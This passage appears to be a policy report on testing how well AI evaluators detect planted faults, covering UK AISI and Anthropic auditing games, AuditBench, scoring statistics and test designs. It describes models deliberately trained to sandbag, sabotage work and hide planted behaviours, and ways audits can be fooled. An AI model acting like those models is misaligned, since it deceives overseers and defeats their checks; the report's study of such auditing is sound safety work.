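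A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were underperforming, and it classified one correctly. It caught one of the two underperforming models but wrongly flagged all three sound ones. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other underperforming model. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, the team had classified two correctly.

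Including sound models in the game showed that the team could hardly tell them from faulty ones. With only faulty models, the first result would have been that the team found one of two, which is mediocre but not alarming. The result does not reflect badly on the team, because the builders were trying to defeat it and chose the tests accordingly. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

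Anthropic had more success when it tested its own pre-release audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the output of an automated auditing agent and classified all five models correctly.

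The agent alone would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts, and the researcher found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts. A performance test should therefore examine the evaluator's software and human reviewers together. It should also include harder cases, because nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing. Anthropic built the models, employed the auditor and published the result, which is fine for research but not for certification.

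### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted every behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of training the model not to reveal it when asked.

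An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

The most important result for a test organiser is that the agent's success rate depended on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs when the 14 behaviours were planted in the easiest way and 22.2 per cent when the same behaviours were planted in the hardest. An organiser could therefore more than double an evaluator's score by choosing only the easiest kind rather than the hardest, so a result means little unless the organiser has measured how hard the test items are.

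AuditBench suits its purpose, which is to compare tools. Before a regulator could use something like it to certify an organisation, quite a lot would have to change:

- AuditBench contains no sound models, and a run with nine wrong guesses and one right guess counts as a success. A certification test would have to penalise false alarms.
- Anyone can download the models and read the list of behaviours. A certification test would need secret items and a steady supply of new ones.
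- The participant would have to be the organisation itself, with its usual staff, tools and deadlines, instead of a standard agent.
- The main set uses a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Frontier evaluators would need larger models, agents that use tools, and faults such as concealed help with cyberattacks.
- Someone without a stake in the participants' success would have to set the pass mark in advance.

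### Checking the test items

A planted fault may not show up reliably in a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* also includes smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed, though different prompts might have given a better result. If an organiser had used the other six without checking, it might have marked an evaluator down for missing faults that hardly ever appeared.

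The training can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend checking that the model shows the behaviour when it should, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its answers and internal workings still look natural. They re-examined a set of published models that use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. On average, these models scored 86 per cent as high as the original model for chat quality and 47 per cent as high for natural-looking reasoning.

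Damage to a model can improve or worsen an evaluator's result. A garbled answer might reveal that someone had altered the model. But some of the car-buying models answered only "yes" or "no" and couldn't explain their decisions, which made the rule harder to find. In both cases the test would partly measure how the evaluator handles a damaged model.

### Hiding the answers and collecting reports

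The people who build the test items should have no contact with those who examine them. UK AISI ran a practice game first, partly to look for gaps in this separation. Its evaluators had to disclose anything they learned by accident, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. An organiser of real tests would need similar arrangements and would also need to remove clues from file names, dates and settings.

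Each report should state whether the model has a fault, what the fault is, how confident the evaluator is and what its evidence is. The organiser should collect all the reports before revealing any answers. To win UK AISI's game outright, the evaluators had to give every faulty model at least a 90 per cent chance of being faulty and every sound model no more than 50 per cent. Their evidence also had to score at least four out of seven for clarity. The clarity rule is useful because a regulator needs a report it can act on, and a lucky guess will seldom come with good evidence.

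### Scoring a measurement

Organisers of proficiency tests commonly score measurements with a *z score*. Eurachem, a network of analytical chemistry organisations, explains that it compares a participant's error with a standard deviation set for the test:

z = (reported value − assigned value) / standard deviation

Suppose the organiser has established that a model gives useful help on 40 per cent of questions, and sets the standard deviation at 5 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 52 per cent scores (52 − 40) / 5 = 2.4. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction requires action, and anything in between is a warning. A score of 2.4 is a warning, so the laboratory should look for the cause, although a competent laboratory would score outside the satisfactory range about one time in 20 by chance.

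The score depends on the chosen standard deviation as well as the laboratory's answer. At 3 points, the same report would score 4 and require action, while at 10 points it would score 1.2 and pass. Eurachem lists five ways to set the standard deviation and says that the choice must fit the aims of the test. One uses the spread of the participants' own results, which seems a poor choice for a young field. If laboratories reported anything from 1 to 60 per cent, the spread would be so wide that nearly all would pass. On 100 questions with a true rate of 40 per cent, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so setting a standard deviation much below 5 points would require more questions.

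In the pathogen laboratory's case, the organiser knows that the model gives useful help on 15 per cent of the questions when a user persists, and sets the standard deviation at 3 points. The laboratory reports 0.5 per cent, so it scores (0.5 − 15) / 3, or about −4.8. The score is negative because the laboratory underestimated the danger.

In chemistry, a result that is too high is usually as bad as one that is too low. This is less clear for AI, because a more skilful evaluator may get more out of a model than the organiser did. If a laboratory reported 52 per cent and its transcripts show the model giving useful help on 52 per cent of the questions, the assigned value was wrong. The organiser should state how persistent the imagined user is, and let laboratories with high scores show their evidence before it marks them down.

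### Scoring detection

A test of detection doesn't produce a measurement, but its results can still be analysed statistically. ISO's standard on statistical methods for proficiency tests also covers tests in which participants sort items into known categories, such as faulty and sound (ISO, 2022).

Suppose a test contains ten faulty models, and an evaluator has to find eight. One that normally finds 90 per cent of such faults will pass about 93 per cent of the time. But one that finds only 70 per cent will pass about 38 per cent of the time, which is uncomfortably often if a miss could mean the release of a dangerous model. More items help a great deal:

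| Faulty models | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the evaluator finds 70% of faults | Chance of passing if it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 93% |
| 30 | 25 | 8% | 93% |

These figures assume that the faults are equally hard to find and that missing one doesn't make the evaluator more likely to miss another. An evaluator with a blind spot for one kind of fault may miss every example of it, so 30 versions of the same fault would provide much less evidence of its performance than 30 different ones.

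Even a perfect score supports only a limited claim. If an evaluator finds 30 faults out of 30, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence that its detection rate is at least about 90 per cent. An evaluator with a 90 per cent rate would find all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a lower rate would do so even less often. At the same confidence level, ten out of ten shows a rate of at least about 74 per cent, and one out of one, the score of each successful team in the Marks study, shows a rate of at least 5 per cent. An evaluator would need to find 59 out of 59 to show a rate of at least 95 per cent.

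The test needs a separate limit on false alarms. An evaluator that learned nothing from the models and flagged each one with an 80 per cent chance would find at least eight of ten faulty models 68 per cent of the time. If the test also included ten sound models and allowed two false alarms, that evaluator would stay within the false-alarm limit about once in 13,000 attempts. A regulator might reasonably tolerate more false alarms than misses, since a false alarm usually causes a developer some delay, but it should set both limits before anyone takes the test.

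### Acting on a failure

If an evaluator fails the test, the organiser should first find the cause. The evaluator might have used a poor method, misread good evidence or run out of time, and each needs a different remedy. If the method was at fault, the evaluator should also recheck its reports from real evaluations, because it may have made the same mistake about models that people are now using.

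Retakes are fair, since an evaluator that finds 90 per cent of faults will still fail the ten-item test about 7 per cent of the time. But unlimited retakes would let weaker evaluators pass. An evaluator that finds only 70 per cent of faults has about a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It would be better to add new items and judge the combined score, so that earlier misses still count.

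If an evaluator failed a test of one skill, a regulator could restrict only the work that depends on that skill. The pathogen laboratory might lose permission to measure how much AI models help with biological weapons until it had changed its method and passed a new test, while its work on information security continued. Suspending an evaluator altogether would be reasonable after repeated failures, or if it had hidden a known mistake.

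### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Nobody knows how well success with planted faults predicts success with faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than models with accidental faults, because the extra training changes only a small part of a model and leaves clear traces. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to audit, because the builders trained them directly to underperform.

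*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that planted behaviours are a reliable test of evaluators. The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in models, including a preference for Italian food. Although they tried to make the models show each behaviour about equally often, the behaviour was much easier to find in some models than in others with tools that examine a model's internal workings. It was often harder to find when it had been mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural faults arise.

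This limits what a pass can show, but a failure is still informative. If an evaluator can't find faults that are probably easy, there is little reason to trust it with harder ones. The organiser can also vary the training methods and add known faults that arose naturally. The best source of these would be model versions that a developer discarded after its staff found something wrong. Developers might be reluctant to share them, and each would need checking for other faults.

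### Can evaluators recognise the altered models?

An evaluator shouldn't be able to tell which models have faults by looking for signs of extra training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two methods that expose planted behaviour by comparing an altered model with a reference model. An evaluator that relied on these methods could do very well in the test but much worse in ordinary work, where it might have no suitable reference model.

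UK AISI dealt with this by forbidding its evaluators to work out which original models the builders had used. It is probably more reliable to give the sound models extra training too, as the builders did by teaching them harmless habits, because evaluators then can't use signs of extra training to tell which models are sound. However, if evaluators would normally have an earlier version for comparison, the organiser should provide one and let them use it.

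### What happens when items leak or methods improve?

Test items lose their value once evaluators know the answers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same auditing game twice. An organiser would have to retire items after a round or two. It could also detect leaked answers by giving laboratories slightly different versions and checking whether any laboratory reported a fault that existed only in a competitor's version.

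Planting the same fault in another model may not produce an equally difficult replacement item. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the Marks model on a different base model with a slightly different training method. Two questioning techniques that had revealed information about the original's objective in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples almost never did so on the new model. The organiser would therefore have to measure the difficulty of each new item. It could do much of this cheaply with AI agents, which it can reset and run many times, although Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail in ways that people would not.

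Better methods also make old test items easier. Two months after AuditBench, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented a small add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviour. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on AuditBench, against 53 per cent for the next best tool in the paper's comparison. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since the revised AuditBench paper gives 58 per cent for its own best tool. With the add-on, UK AISI's underperforming models described themselves as underperforming in 33 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that did not underperform.

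Passing a test in 2025 would be weak evidence about an evaluator's work at the end of 2026, so a certificate should expire after perhaps a year. Each round of testing should include some faults that the newest methods find only sometimes.

### Can a small field afford it?

UK AISI's evaluators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, a test with 30 faulty models and no sound ones would take 1,440 person-hours, or nine weeks for a team of four. Few evaluators could spare that time every year.

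The cost could come down in several ways. Laboratories could share the cost of building items by taking part in the same round. An evaluator could examine ten items a year and build a record of 30 over three years, although its staff and methods might change in that time. Narrower tasks would also reduce the cost. The auditor in Anthropic's exercise needed only two hours for five models, because an agent had already collected the transcripts and the saboteurs were fairly obvious.

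Automation may eventually make larger tests practical, since an agent can examine 30 models at once. But the human work would remain expensive, and in Anthropic's exercise it was needed to find all three saboteurs rather than just one.

A regulator would have to accept some uncertainty, because a ten-item test is too weak to separate good evaluators from mediocre ones. It would usually expose a very bad one, however. An evaluator that finds only 30 per cent of faults would find eight or more out of ten about once in 600 attempts.

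### Declared rounds, blind insertion or a second team?

An organiser could give the evaluator a test with planted faults, either openly or disguised as ordinary work, or have a second team repeat a real evaluation.

| Design | What it measures well | Main weakness | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared round | Skill, with a known answer and the same items for everyone | Evaluators may make a special effort | Little, if the organiser uses models that anyone can download |
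| Blind insertion | Ordinary work, including care and leniency | Hard to disguise, and few items | Close cooperation and secrecy |
| Repeat by a second team | Performance on real models with natural faults | Both teams may miss the same fault | A second period of access to the same version |

Declared rounds are the easiest to start. They could use models with public parameters, so no developer could block them. This matters because, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. The results would show how well an evaluator performs when it tries hard, which may be better than its usual performance, as drug-testing laboratories demonstrated.

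For a blind test, a developer would have to give the evaluator an altered model as if it were a real one. An entirely fake model would probably arouse suspicion and waste weeks of scarce expert time. Altering one of several versions might be more practical, since evaluators sometimes receive a few versions of the same model anyway. Contracts could state that some versions will contain planted faults, without specifying when, so that nobody has to lie. The test's organiser should choose the fault, because a developer could otherwise pick an easy one for an evaluator it likes.

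Closer access could make it harder to hide a test from the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe a September 2026 commitment by Anthropic and OpenAI to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Such an evaluator might see the messages in which staff arranged the test.

Repeat evaluations avoid the doubts about planted faults. They can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in a model and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first team also found. This suggests that the first team detects about 80 per cent of faults, so its 12 imply a total of about 15. The two teams together found 14, so they probably missed one. This method works only if the teams search independently, because two teams with the same faulty method would appear to have found nearly everything.

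For the next few years, the best plan would probably be to test every evaluator whose reports a regulator relies on in yearly declared rounds, and to repeat the evaluations for a random sample of real jobs. Blind insertion could begin with one or two willing developers. If evaluators did much worse on the disguised faults than in the declared rounds, the regulator would have a good reason to make blind tests compulsory.
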